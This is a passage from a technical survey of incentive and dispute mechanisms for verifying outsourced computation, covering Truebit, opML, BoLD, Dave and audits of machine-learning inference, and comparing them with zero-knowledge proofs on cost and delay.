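A checker also needs to have a large enough stake at risk. Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, found that a checker with a very small stake does better by challenging at random and accepting the occasional penalty than by paying for a real check. A flat fee for checking doesn't solve the problem either because, as Teutsch and Reitwießner point out, someone who finds no error gets the same fee whether or not they looked.

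### Forced errors and jackpots

Truebit gives checkers errors to find. About once in every thousand tasks, the provider has to present a wrong answer, and whoever challenges it wins a jackpot. It works as follows:

1. The provider commits to a secret random number before it takes on a task.
2. It computes the task and commits to two answers, one right and one wrong.
3. The hash of the next block on the blockchain, combined with the secret number, determines which answer it must present.
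4. Checkers decide whether to challenge the answer.
5. The provider reveals the secret number, which shows whether the error was forced. If it was, the provider must also reveal the right answer, so the client still gets what it paid for.

The provider learns whether it must present an error only after it has committed to its answers, and the checkers learn this only after they have decided whether to challenge. If a check costs $1, a lone checker needs a jackpot of at least $1,000 to break even. The contract pays out at most a third of its jackpot fund at once, so the fund must hold at least $3,000.

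A checker could try to win more of the jackpot by challenging from several accounts. To prevent this, Teutsch and Reitwießner halve the total payout with each additional challenge. One challenger gets $1,000, two share $500, and three share $250. But an attacker can exploit this rule by waiting for a forced error and challenging it a hundred times, which reduces the jackpot to almost nothing. Once honest checkers have given up, the attacker can submit a false result.

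Teutsch and Reitwießner respond that honest checkers should pick tasks at random and ignore such disappointments. With an average of five honest checkers per task, the probability that at least one checks any given task is more than 99%. This strategy requires checkers to keep working after someone has destroyed their income, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that they work only for profit.

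Others found more flaws after the first version of the paper. A provider could publish its secret number early to show that no error was forced, which would leave checkers with no jackpot to look for. Truebit's revised rules burn half the deposit of a provider that does this and give the other half to whoever reports it. A provider could also commit to two wrong answers, since nobody had a reason to check the second. Checkers must now choose which answer to challenge before they know which one the provider will present.

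Koch and Reitwießner (2018) proposed a replacement in *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit*, arguing that jackpots make a checker's income too hard to predict. Someone who checks 1,000 tasks has a 37% chance of finding no forced error. Checkers would therefore want to form pools to share the risk, and members of a pool might stop challenging one another's answers. The replacement drops forced errors and pays at least two randomly chosen providers to do each task. This is essentially refereed delegation, and providers can't skip the work by staying silent because each must submit an answer.

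### Attention challenges

An attention challenge penalizes checkers who cannot show that they know the result. In opML's version, the provider first publishes only a hash of its address and the result. Each checker hashes its own address with the result it computed. If the hash is below a set threshold, which happens with probability p_t, the checker must respond on the blockchain. The provider then reveals the result. Once that result is final, the provider can accuse any checker who should have responded but did not, and that checker loses a deposit G.

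If the provider never cheats, checking costs C and not checking costs p_t·G on average. Conway and colleagues prove that when p_t·G is greater than C, the checker always checks and the provider never cheats. Unlike a larger bond, this condition removes the random cheating altogether, at least in the model.

Their worked example does not meet this condition. It uses a computing cost of $0.001 for 1,000 tokens, a response probability of 0.1% and a deposit of $1. Both p_t·G and C are then $0.001, so a checker facing an honest provider has no reason to prefer checking. Conway and colleagues chose the values that minimize the cost of the scheme, and at those values p_t·G always equals C.

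The example assumes that responding on the blockchain costs $1 in gas, but the proof leaves this out of the checker's payoff. A checker who pays $1 to respond gains nothing by saving a $1 deposit. If checkers pay for their own gas, the condition becomes p_t·(G − 1) > C, and the deposit has to exceed $2, so a slight increase from $1 would not be enough. By the paper's cost formula, the scheme then costs just over $0.003 per request instead of $0.002. This is still cheap, but it is three times the cost of the inference, and the check itself costs another $0.001.

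Mamageishvili and Felten include the cost of posting in their version and let the protocol pay checkers for correct responses. The protocol spends least when it requests responses very rarely and pays a lot for each one, which brings the average payment close to the cost of a check. If requests are too rare, however, a single payment becomes too large.

An attention challenge shows that a checker knows the result, but not that it computed the result. If the answer is yes or no, a lazy checker can hash each option with the provider's address, see which hash matches the provider's commitment, and respond as if it had done the work. Adding a hash of the intermediate results to the answer would make guessing impractical, but a dishonest provider could still privately send its false result to lazy checkers, who could then respond to challenges without noticing the error.

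Two later papers continue this work for rollups. *Proof of Diligence* (2024) looks for incentives that make parties called watchtowers watch consistently for false claims. *Looking for Attention* (2025) designs randomized attention tests.

### Random audits

A client can also have a few results checked at random and impose a large penalty for each false one. TAO, the dispute game with numerical tolerances, combines such audits with voluntary challenges. Yao and colleagues calculate the penalty needed to deter a provider from running a cheaper model:

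penalty > saving from cheating / (detection rate − false accusation rate)

With a detection rate of 5% and no false accusations, the penalty must exceed 20 times the saving to deter cheating. A provider that saves one cent per request by substituting a smaller model would have to lose more than 20 cents when caught. False accusations raise the minimum penalty because honest providers sometimes pay it too. At a false accusation rate of 1%, the penalty must exceed 25 times the saving, and at 5% no penalty is large enough.

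The detection rate in this formula includes voluntary challenges, which Yao and colleagues describe as free extra security. But the verifier's dilemma suggests that volunteers will lose interest if cheating becomes rare. Getting the whole 5% from audits, which users pay for through their fees, is safer. Having one auditor rerun each selected job adds about 5% to the computation.

The penalty also has to grow with what the provider stands to gain. If a provider would gain $10,000 from a single false answer and the detection rate is 5%, only a penalty of more than $190,000 would deter it. Yao and colleagues set this kind of attack aside because finding errors that escape TAO's thresholds would cost the provider more than its fee. That argument fails if someone else is paying the provider to change the answer.

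The provider must not know in advance which results somebody will check. *VeriLLM* draws its samples after the parties have committed to their results. It also disguises verification requests as ordinary ones, so nodes cannot put less effort into one kind than the other. *IMMACULATE* audits a random subset of requests to closed models, and the provider must supply cryptographic proofs for them. These proofs keep the weights secret, and no challenger needs its own copy of the model.

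*EigenAI* has two levels of checking. In a "light audit", a client can ask a few randomly selected nodes to rerun an answer. Failing a light audit carries no penalty, so these audits deter cheating only if a failure leads to a full challenge. In a full challenge, a committee reruns the answer, and a conviction requires at least two-thirds of its votes, weighted by stake. A coalition with more than a third of the votes can therefore block a conviction, even if every honest member has found the error.

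### When the same stake covers many requests

Providers typically answer thousands of requests while one deposit is at stake. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) shows that a penalty large enough to deter cheating once may be too small to deter it repeatedly. This happens when the contract takes only a fraction of the deposit each time the provider is caught.

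Suppose a provider has staked $10,000 and saves $20 a day by using a cheaper model. Auditors catch the provider on 1% of days, and each time it loses 20% of its stake. At first the expected penalty is 0.01 × 0.2 × $10,000 = $20 a day, so the provider gains nothing on average by cheating. After it has been caught once, its stake is $8,000 and the expected penalty falls to $16 a day. Cheating still saves $20 a day, so it is now profitable, and each further penalty makes it more so.

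Shang and colleagues calculate how much larger the initial penalty must be. If a provider has a 95% chance of still working with the service the next day, a margin of 3.8% is enough at these audit and penalty rates. If the chance is 99.9%, the penalty must be three times as large, by the same formula. They estimate that cheating could increase a provider's earnings by 5.4% to 8.2% under EigenAI's rules and by 2.6% to 3.9% under VeriLLM's, although both schemes pass the one-round test.

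Expelling providers whose stake falls too low hardly helps, because they can cheat profitably until then. Taking the whole stake at the first offence avoids this problem, but a mistaken audit could then cost an honest provider its entire stake. Shang and colleagues instead propose checking providers more often after suspicious results, basing penalties on reputation, and releasing stakes gradually. In their simulations, this cut the profit from cheating by 31% to 54%. A simpler remedy would be to make providers restore their stake after each penalty before taking more work.

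### Bribes and copied answers

All these schemes assume that checkers act separately. A provider that knows who they are can pay them to stay silent. If a false result is worth $1,000 to the provider, and each of ten checkers could earn $60 by exposing it, the provider can offer each checker $61 and still keep $390.

Bribery is harder if anyone can challenge without registering first. Mamageishvili and Felten consider "silent validators", who deposit nothing and step in only when the registered checkers have missed a false claim. They then collect the deposits of the provider and all the registered checkers. Silent validators will check only if they expect enough missed claims to make it worthwhile. With one registered checker and one silent one, the silent one never checks in equilibrium. Few organizations own enough hardware to rerun a very large neural network, so there may also be few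 potential challengers, and a provider could probably list them.

A provider can also challenge its own results. If the winner of a dispute received the loser's entire deposit, a provider could publish a false result, expose it from a second account before anyone else did, and lose nothing. Truebit, Arbitrum and opML's attention challenges all withhold or burn part of the money for reasons like this.

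When several providers must submit answers, they may do the work once and copy the result. Koch and Reitwießner try to prevent this with a "proof of independent execution". Each provider chooses a secret and mixes it into the hash of every state in its trace. It then builds a Merkle tree from these hashes and publishes the root and a membership proof for one leaf. The root determines which leaf is used, so the provider cannot choose it. Two honest providers get the same answer but different trees, and a provider that copied only the answer cannot build a tree.

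To copy successfully, a lazy provider needs either all the states, which may take longer to send than to compute, or a partner who knows its secret and builds the tree for it. Sharing the secret is risky because anyone who reveals another provider's secret before the deadline receives half of that provider's deposit. Koch and Reitwießner only conjecture that there is no other way to build a valid tree. Their scheme also cannot detect when two accounts have the same owner, who has no reason to reveal its own secret.

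Choosing providers at random makes it harder for one owner to fill every place on a task. If each task goes to two providers, an attacker with a sixth of the accounts in the pool has at most a 1 in 36 chance of filling both places on a given task. With three providers, the chance of filling all three is at most 1 in 216. This is reassuring if the attacker wants to falsify one particular result. But an attacker willing to falsify any result can work honestly until it holds both places, which takes about 36 tasks on average.

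As a last defence, Koch and Reitwießner allow outsiders to challenge the agreed answer. They argue that any member of a cartel would do best to challenge it from a secret account and collect the others' deposits. But their payment formula gives a lone challenger half of all the deposits that the cheats lose, so betrayal is profitable only when the task has three or more providers. In a cartel of two, the traitor would only get back the amount of its own lost deposit.

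### Contracts that reward betrayal

In *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2017) designed a stronger incentive for a client who hires only two cloud providers. For example, the client might pay each cloud 15 for a task that costs 10 to compute, and require a deposit of 60 from each. If the clouds' answers differ, a trusted third party recomputes the task for a fee of 40. The cloud that cheated loses its deposit, and the honest one receives what is left of it after the fee.

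Each cloud would earn 15 if both agreed on a made-up answer, compared with 5 for honest work. But if one expects the other to submit the made-up answer, it can earn 25 by computing the right one. Each knows the other has this incentive, so neither can trust the deal. Dong and colleagues call this arrangement the Prisoner's contract, after the prisoner's dilemma.

The clouds can get around the Prisoner's contract with a secret smart contract of their own. The cloud that proposes the collusion pays the other a bribe of 5, and each deposits 90, which it forfeits if it breaks the deal. Honest work would then cost the second cloud 65, so the Prisoner's contract alone no longer prevents collusion.

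The client responds with a third contract, the Traitor's contract, for the first cloud that reports a plot. The informer submits the made-up answer as agreed, so it keeps its deposit in the secret contract, and sends the right answer to the client separately. The client calls in the third party, repays the informer's losses and adds a reward. The payoffs, after computing costs, are:

| What happens | Cloud that starts the plot | Other cloud |
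|---|---|---|
| No plot, both honest | 5 | 5 |
| Both cheat without a secret contract | 15 | 15 |
| The first cheats, the second is honest | −60 | 25 |
| Both cheat under the secret contract | 10 | 20 |
| Both cheat, but the second reports it | −65 | 30 |

The second cloud does best by joining the plot and reporting it. The first cloud can foresee this, so it never starts a plot. A cloud that falsely accuses an honest partner of plotting loses 40. Dong and colleagues proved that honest work is the only equilibrium under their assumptions, and ran each contract on Ethereum for less than a dollar.

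One of those assumptions is a third party able to recompute the whole task. A dispute game would need only a weak referee, which should also reduce the fee and therefore the deposits. The other assumptions are harder to remove. The clouds must have different owners, since a company that secretly owned both would gain nothing by reporting its own cheating, and nobody outside the contracts may pay them to cheat. Dong and colleagues suggest making the deposit larger than any outside bribe, but the client would have to guess how much its rivals might offer. If someone wants a backdoor in a model that many people will use, the client may have no way to estimate what the backdoor is worth to them.

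## Delay, griefing and exhaustion of honest parties

A party that cannot win a dispute may still gain by prolonging it or making it expensive. Users cannot complete withdrawals from a rollup to Ethereum while its state is in dispute. Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira (2024), in *Dave*, suggest that a rival might delay withdrawals to damage the rollup's reputation, or a criminal might do so to extort money.

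A delay attack postpones a correct result. Griefing means spending money to make others lose money, ideally more than the attacker spends. In a resource exhaustion attack, the attacker forces honest parties to keep spending on bonds, transaction fees and computing until they cannot afford the next move. Exhaustion is the most dangerous of the three because a party that stops answering loses, which can let a false result become final. Even if the rules refund honest parties after they win, those parties need the money during the dispute.

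### Why the challenge window lasts about a week

The moves in a rollup dispute take only a few hours if both sides reply promptly. The challenge window is much longer to allow for censorship. The computers that assemble Ethereum's blocks choose which transactions to include, so an attacker who controls enough of them can keep out an honest party's moves until that party runs out of time.

Donnoh's *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks* traces the usual seven-day challenge period to the worst case, in which a majority of Ethereum's validators join the censorship. Everyone else would then have to agree on new software that confiscates the censors' deposits. Buterin's *I think it's ok to allow stage 1 rollups shorter withdrawal windows* quotes a timeline that allows one day to detect the attack, five to prepare and activate the new software, and one to play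 the dispute game. Donnoh knows of no precise discussion of how this response would work, so the seven days are a rough guess.

Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, would accept a challenge period of one or two days for rollups that still have a council able to intervene. L2BEAT lowered its minimum for these rollups from seven days to five in *Stage 1 update*, allowing one day for attacks that rely on bribes and four for network failures.

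*Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who lacks a majority but can bribe whoever assembles the next block to leave out the defender's move. At each move, the attacker either pays to run down the defender's clock or saves the money for later. Berger and colleagues work out how long the window must be for the defender to succeed, given the number of moves and both sides' budgets. Using fewer moves can therefore help against bribery, even though it does little against a censoring majority.

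### Seventy days for ten challengers

A window of any length gives little protection against delay if attackers can queue up. Conway and colleagues calculate the worst case for opML. Suppose that the program takes at most T_e to run, that each dispute takes at most T_d, and that m − 1 of the m challengers are hostile. They dispute a correct result one after another. The provider wins every time, but the client has to wait for the last dispute to end, so the result becomes final after at most

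T_e + (m − 1) × T_d.

If each dispute takes seven days, ten hostile challengers can delay acceptance of a correct result by 70 days. A dishonest provider's accomplices can delay rejection of a false result for just as long by starting pointless disputes that keep the honest challenger waiting.

The formula treats m as fixed, but on a blockchain one attacker can pose as many challengers by posting a bond for each, which is called a Sybil attack. If all the disputes ran at once, they could end within a week, but the provider would have to defend itself in all of them simultaneously.

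Arbitrum's first deployed protocol allowed each party only one dispute at a time, which made delays even longer. *BoLD* describes an attacker with several accounts who backs a false result with one and the correct result with the rest. The account backing the false result disputes with each of the others before any honest party gets a turn. In each dispute, both sides use up their full clocks, and then the account backing the correct result loses on purpose. Each dispute therefore lasts two challenge windows, and ten accounts can cause a delay of about 20 weeks. For this reason, Arbitrum let only approved parties take part until it adopted BoLD.

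### BoLD

BoLD removes the queue by running all disputes at once. To keep this manageable, each claim commits to the whole history of the computation, as in Nehab and Teixeira's tournament. Honest parties can therefore continue one another's work without trusting each other, and together they need only one bond for the correct claim.

Each claim has a timer that runs while no rival contradicts it. When a rival appears, the parties split their claims into smaller ones, each with its own timer. A false claim gains time only while nobody answers it. The contract combines the timers to determine which original claim wins.

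The dispute ends within 2 × (C + D), where C is the total time the attacker can censor others and D is the time needed for the moves. If C is one week and D is a few hours, the limit is just over two weeks, however many accounts the attacker has. Arbitrum's documentation also gives a maximum of 14 days and says that a last-minute dispute could cause the second week of delay. Shoup, who defends BoLD, writes in *Fraud Proof Protocols* that the attacker would also have to censor honest parties to cause that delay.

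This speed requires honest parties to answer every false claim in parallel. To reduce computation, the deployed version searches at three levels of detail and requires a bond at each. Arbitrum recommends 3,600 ETH for the main claim (about $9.2 million at the exchange rate in its documentation), 555 ETH for the next level and 79 ETH for the finest.

Arbitrum based the largest bond on how much harm a delay could do. In October 2024, its bridge to Ethereum held about $3.4 billion. If everyone wanted to withdraw at once, an extra week of delay would cost them about $3.3 million at 5% annual interest, so Arbitrum recommended a bond of more than $3.7 million.

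With these bonds, an attacker has to spend $6.46 for every dollar defenders spend, even when transaction fees are very high. Defending against a $100 million attack would cost about $15.5 million. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 would be safer, but Arbitrum calculates that it would require a bond of a million ETH.

Nehab and colleagues object that few independent parties can afford BoLD's bonds, and that a rich enough attacker could exhaust the defenders' funds and take everything the rollup holds. Arbitrum replies that honest parties can pool their money in a contract without trusting one another, and that the rollup needs only one honest party to post claims. Pooling addresses the first objection better than the second, because members would have to raise a very large sum within days to hold off a rich attacker.

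### Tournaments and Dave

Cartesi, whose machine Nehab and Teixeira used, takes the opposite approach with a knockout tournament. False claims mostly eliminate one another, so the honest party faces only one opponent at a time.

However, each round can take a week. *BoLD* calculates that eight false claims could prolong a single-level tournament to five weeks, compared with two weeks for BoLD. If the attacker does not censor anyone, the tournament could take four weeks and BoLD one. Searching at several levels makes the delay much longer, because each match can lead to a smaller tournament. The paper estimates that an attacker could use fewer than 80 bonds to prolong a two-level tournament to 16 weeks or a three-level one to 27.

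Dave, a later design by Nehab and colleagues, keeps the elimination but shortens the rounds. The older tournament gives each claim about a week on its clock in every match, in case the attacker is censoring its defenders. But the attacker can censor for only about a week in the whole dispute, so most of this time is unnecessary. Dave works as follows:

1. In each round, it sorts the remaining claims by their number of losses and divides them into groups of, for example, four.
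2. Each claim plays every other claim in its group. Its clock allows eight hours for censorship, in addition to the time needed for its moves.
3. Every claim except the winner of each group receives one loss.
4. A claim drops out after 21 losses.

The attacker must use up eight hours of censorship each time it makes the honest claim lose a round. The designers calculate that it can do this at most 20 times in a week, so the honest claim always survives. Sorting claims by losses stops the attacker from sacrificing half of its claims to keep the other half at zero losses.

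Nehab and colleagues proved that the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of claims. They calculate that, without censorship, a dispute with 16 claims would take up to 22 days and one with a million claims up to 35. A week of censorship would add 15 days.

### A three-million-ether attack

The designs differ most when the attacker is very rich. Nehab and colleagues compare them for an attacker willing to lose 3 million ETH:

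| Design | Honest party's bond | Its other costs | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoLD, three levels | 3,600 ETH | 461,539 ETH | 1 week |
| BoLD, one level | 1,000 ETH | 3,000 ETH | 1 week |
| Tournament, one level | 1 ETH | 1 ETH | 22 weeks |
| Dave | 3 ETH | 7 ETH | 5 weeks |

In Optimism's game, where every move requires a bond, the defenders would reportedly need funds equal to at least 51% of what the attacker is willing to lose.

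Shoup's calculation shows where the figures for one-level BoLD come from. An attacker with a budget T can afford T/B false claims at a bond of B each. If answering one claim costs P, the honest party needs

C = (T/B) × P + B.

A higher bond B means fewer false claims, but the honest party must also put up more money. The total C is lowest when B = √(TP), which gives C = 2√(TP). For T = 3 million ETH and P = 1.3 ETH, the bond is about 2,000 ETH and the total is about 4,000 ETH, as in the table. Quadrupling the attacker's budget only doubles the cost of defence. Shoup calls T/C the griefing ratio, which is about 750 here and 300,000 for Dave.

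Shoup considers it unfair to compare Dave with three-level BoLD. Dave avoids multiple levels by using a validity proof to check a large final step, and BoLD could do the same. Both designs would then be cheap enough to defend, and the choice between them would depend more on how they handle small attacks.

Shoup prefers BoLD to Dave on delay. If the attacker does not censor anyone, false claims add at most a few hours to BoLD's usual one-week wait. In Dave, a single false claim adds 1.75 days, and eight extend the week to 12 days. The single claim costs the attacker only a 3 ETH bond. At Arbitrum's average rate of withdrawals, users would lose about 1.4 ETH in interest, which is less than the attacker would lose. But if one user were withdrawing 100,000 ETH, which has happened a few times, that user would lose about 24 ETH, or eight times the bond.

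These figures are for a faster variant of Dave with ten-hour rounds, and Nehab and colleagues have not proved its time bound. In the version they analysed, rounds last 18 hours. One false claim could then last for 21 rounds, or almost 16 days, and the user would lose about 120 ETH. Dave is therefore much better at securing the correct result than at delivering it quickly. A higher bond would discourage such attacks but also exclude some honest parties.

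Shoup's preferred solution is to end the interactive dispute once there are about ten false claims and prove the whole disputed result cryptographically. For a rollup, this would limit the honest party's costs to about 1.8 ETH, however many attackers there were.

*BATTLE for Bitcoin* (Lerner and Futoransky, 2025) adapts another tournament to the Bitcoin blockchain. The honest party reuses the money it wins from beaten opponents, so the amount it needs at the start stays constant. But the number of transactions participants must sign beforehand grows with the square of the number of participants, and is on the order of a million for 1,000 participants.

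### What runs in 2026

Arbitrum's main rollup uses the three-level version of BoLD. Its window is 6.4 days, and The Block reported a limit of about 12 days for resolving disputes. Other rollups can adopt BoLD, but Arbitrum does not endorse opening it to everyone under different settings, because of the risk of spam and attacks.

Cartesi's tournament also runs on Ethereum, but only as a test. According to L2BEAT's *Cartesi PRT Honeypot v2*, it protects donated money that anyone can try to steal by breaking the system. The bond is about 0.23 ETH. Disputes have three levels, the arrangement *BoLD* criticizes as slow. The first version launched in June 2025 and reached a "fail-stop state" that September. Cartesi deployed the second in November.

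Dave appears not to be in use yet. In the discussion of *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm*, its designers said they had no complete implementation and their cost figures were approximate. When Cartesi introduced the test, it said Dave would follow later. The comparison above is therefore based mostly on calculations, including the figures for the deployed version of BoLD.

### Reruns and deadlines in machine learning

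In rollup disputes, the main worry is that an honest party's moves will not reach the referee in time. In disputes about neural networks, the honest party may also need a long time to compute its next move. The figures below are derived from the rules of Verde, the dispute protocol for training, not measured.

Suppose a training run takes 60 days and each party keeps 20 checkpoints. Once the parties find the first checkpoint on which they differ, the honest party must rerun a twentieth of the training, which takes three days. The finer search adds a few hours. An honest challenger whose hardware is four times slower would need more than 12 days in total, so it would lose if it had only seven days on its clock. With 100 checkpoints, it would need only about two and a half days, but it would have to store five times as much data, or several terabytes even for a model with 8 billion parameters.

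The challenger also has to find the error first. If it starts only when the provider delivers the model, it needs 60 days on equal hardware and 240 on the slower machine, so a week-long window would be too short. It could train alongside the provider, or the provider could commit to each checkpoint during the run so that several challengers could check different parts straight away.

Attackers can make false claims without doing the computation needed to refute them. Arbitrum gives this as a reason for charging for claims in rollup disputes, and the problem is worse for training. An attacker could copy the honest hashes up to some checkpoint and make up the rest. Twenty such claims, with the false hashes starting in a different interval each time, would force the honest party to repeat the whole run, plus about 5% for the finer searches. If the run cost $1 million, answering each claim would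 cost about $53,000. The bond would have to be at least that high to repay the honest party, which would deter many small challengers.

With BoLD's approach, the honest party might have to rerun all 20 intervals at once, on up to 20 times as much hardware. A tournament would spread out the work, but its rounds would have to be much longer. Dave allows two hours for all the moves in a match. If it allowed three days for a rerun instead, 21 rounds would take at least nine weeks, although its designers could choose fewer and longer rounds.

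Some of these problems disappear when the client or a court is the referee. There is no block producer to bribe into censoring messages, so the deadline can depend on how long the reruns take. The client also chooses the providers and can refuse anonymous accounts. The deadline would still have to give a slow but honest provider enough time to answer, and a dishonest one could use that time to stall.

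There is little experimental evidence on these attacks. The published tests of opML and Verde did not include a stalling opponent. Nehab and Teixeira measured a contest against 300 dishonest parties, but *BoLD* points out that their paper does not model censorship.

### Withheld weights and data

A challenger can meet a deadline only if it has the data it needs. Rollups provide this data by publishing their transactions. In Cartesi's test system, for example, all the data needed for a proof is on Ethereum. The weights of a neural network are usually too large to publish this way, and opML simply assumes that challengers can get them.

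A dishonest provider could withhold the weights, or release them on the last day of the challenge window, when nobody has time to rerun the model. If a challenger complains, the referee cannot easily tell whether the provider refused to send the data or the challenger is falsely claiming that it never arrived.

The referee could order the provider to publish the data. This works for a few kilobytes, such as the inputs to one machine instruction. But an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 32 GB, which would be about 235 million pieces if uploaded 136 bytes at a time, as Optimism does with large data. If the provider had to pay for the upload, a false complaint would also be a cheap way to grief it.

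Arranging access to the data before the work begins is safer. Verde avoids the problem because the client supplies everything a challenger needs, whereas a challenger who copies the provider's rounding has to wait for the provider's log. Where the provider holds some of the data, a contract could delay the challenge window until several independent parties confirm that they have downloaded everything. This would prevent the provider from releasing data at the last minute, but the client would have to trust at least one of those parties not to confirm falsely.

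None of this helps when the provider keeps its model secret, because outsiders cannot check the answer. A longer challenge window would then only make the client wait longer.

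## Costs and guarantees compared with cryptographic proofs

A validity proof lets a client check an answer without rerunning the model, having a copy of it or relying on a challenger. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights once. With each answer, it sends a proof that the committed model produces this output from the given prompt and random seed. Anyone can check the proof, even if no honest party ran the model. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim, so a company can prove how it used a model without revealing the model.

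To build a proof, the provider writes the computation as equations between whole numbers and commits to every intermediate value. It then has to show that all the equations hold at once. The protocol multiplies each equation's error by a random number before adding them up, because otherwise an error of 1 in one step and −1 in another would cancel out. If the random numbers are 3 and 8, for example, the total is 3 − 8 = −5 instead of 0, which exposes the cheating. The random numbers come from hashing the commitments, so the provider cannot choose its errors to suit them.

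*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system of this kind that runs on one GPU. An attempt to prove a false answer succeeds with probability about 2⁻¹⁰³, if the hash function behaves ideally. Proofs take a lot of computation because, for 4,096 tokens of a language model with 32 billion parameters, the provider commits to 117 billion numbers and looks up another 108 billion in tables.

| | Refereed delegation | Optimistic verification | Validity proof |
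|---|---|---|---|
| Providers' computing | Two or more runs | One run | One run and a proof worth dozens more |
| Result is final | When the results match | When the challenge window closes | After proving and checking |
| Client relies on | One honest provider and the referee | One honest challenger who checks in time, and the referee | The hash function and the proof software |
| Who needs the weights and inputs | Every provider | The provider and challengers | The provider alone, if the proof is zero-knowledge |
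| Numbers | Identical, or within a tolerance | Identical, or within a tolerance | Usually integers |
| Work for the checker | Comparing hashes, and one small step in a dispute | A full rerun for the challenger, one small step for the referee | Seconds on an ordinary processor |

### What a proof costs in 2026

When Arun and colleagues published Verde in 2025, they estimated that a cryptographic proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the model. Anchuri and colleagues give a typical figure of at least 1,000 times. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026), Pal, Zahran and colleagues still called cryptographic proofs infeasible for large models.

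These estimates are out of date for inference. The table compares zkLLM, a proof system from 2024, with Sable and with FlashProve, which Anthropic announced in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026):

| System | Model | GPU | Tokens | Proving time | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2, 13 billion parameters | A100 | 2,048 | 803 s | – |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 50 |
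| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | RTX PRO 6000 | 16,384 | 397.5 s | 41 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion (16 billion used per token) | H100 | 24 × 1,024 | 223 s | 71–93 |

The values of k have different baselines. Solberg divides Sable's proving time by the time the same 8-bit integer model takes to run, which is 1.86 seconds for 4,096 tokens. If the baseline is instead an ordinary 8-bit floating-point version running on SGLang, k is about 90. A third model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has a k of only 17 to 21, mainly because its integer version generates text slowly. For reading a prompt alone, its k is 41.

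FlashProve's figure comes from *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) and is relative to reading a prompt in vLLM on eight H100s. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a similar range of 70 to 95. By default, each FlashProve proof covers one token, the model's top choice after the given text. A Sable proof covers a whole reply, including the random choice of tokens and the decision to stop, whereas FlashProve would accept a reply that the provider had cut short. But FlashProve's proofs are zero-knowledge and about 19 MB each, while Sable's are not zero-knowledge and start at about 106 MiB.

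The start-up Attestable has reported proving 53 tokens per second for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on one H100, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. This is similar to the 41 to 65 tokens per second that Sable reaches with Qwen2.5. Attestable has released nothing that outsiders could use to repeat its test, but Sable's results make the figure plausible.

Proofs of training are less advanced. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 seconds of proving per step when a provider trains a small set of added weights on 2,048 tokens. Proving a run of 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours, and the client could check the final proof in a fifth of a second. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports a proving time of 130.6 seconds for a 512-token sample with a 13-billion-parameter model, not counting the commitment to the weights. At that rate, proving a training step of a million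 tokens in 512-token pieces would take about three days.

### Two runs or one proof

Suppose a client hires n providers, reproducible software multiplies the cost of each run by a, and a fraction p of jobs lead to a dispute that costs d. In units of one ordinary run, refereed delegation costs

n × a + p × d.

Running Llama-1B on an A100 took about 1.6 times as much compute with RepOps as without it. Two providers therefore use about 3.2 times the compute of one ordinary run, plus p × d, where p is the probability of a dispute and d is the extra compute a dispute requires, measured in ordinary runs. The p × d term is usually tiny. In a Verde dispute with 20 checkpoints, each provider reruns 5.3% of the training, so d is about 0.17. If one job in a hundred leads to a dispute, the total rises from 3.2 to 3.2017.

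The slowdown a matters far more. It was about 5 for OPEN-1B, compared with ordinary optimized training, and two providers would then cost 10. A proof costs this many times as much as refereed delegation:

| k | Compared with two providers at 1.6 | Compared with two providers at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,125 | 1,000 |
| 90 | 28 | 9 |
| 50 | 16 | 5 |

Sable's own integer model allows a fairer comparison. It gives identical results on any machine that runs it correctly, so two providers could also use it in a dispute game. Together they would need 3.7 seconds of GPU time for 4,096 tokens. One run and its proof take 94 seconds, about 25 times as much as refereed delegation. Running and proving every job would take almost 50 times as much GPU time as having one provider run every job and an auditor rerun 5% of them.

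At $2.50 per GPU-hour, Solberg estimates that the proof costs 6.4 cents, while a rerun costs about 0.13 cents, a difference of only about 6 cents. Most chatbot users would not pay 6 cents to check an answer, but a bank might pay that to check a single large loan decision.

Proofs compare better with reruns as more people want to check, because a provider makes a proof once and everyone can use it. If 100 parties who don't trust one another each reran the job instead, their reruns would together cost twice as much as Sable's proof. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core, and Solberg expects a fully compiled checker to take only a few seconds. Someone who already has a suitable GPU and the public weights can still get an answer faster by rerunning the model.

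### Which result becomes final first

Conway and colleagues point out that an optimistic result can become final before a proof is ready if proving takes longer than the challenge window. For inference, this now happens much less often. At Sable's speed for 4,096-token requests, one GPU can prove about 27 million tokens in seven days, the challenge window common on rollups, so almost any single answer would become final sooner with a proof.

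If the client is the referee, it can use a much shorter challenge window. A challenger who is standing by can rerun a 4,096-token answer in two seconds, so even a one-minute window would leave time to object. Proving and checking the same answer with Sable takes about 111 seconds. Refereed delegation is even faster than a one-minute window when nobody cheats, because the client can accept the answer as soon as the hashes match. A dispute would delay refereed delegation or the challenge-window method, but a dishonest party cannot prolong the checking of a proof.

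The argument is stronger for large training runs. If k were 50 for training too, proving a 60-day run on the same hardware would take more than eight years. The provider could prove different steps on different machines, but it would need 50 times its original hardware to finish in 60 days. A challenger that trained alongside the provider would need only as much hardware as the provider used for training, and could finish at almost the same time.

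### Secret weights and whole numbers

The clearest advantage of a zero-knowledge proof over a dispute game is secrecy, because a dispute game works only if challengers have the model's weights. Refereed delegation also gives the client's prompt to several providers instead of one.

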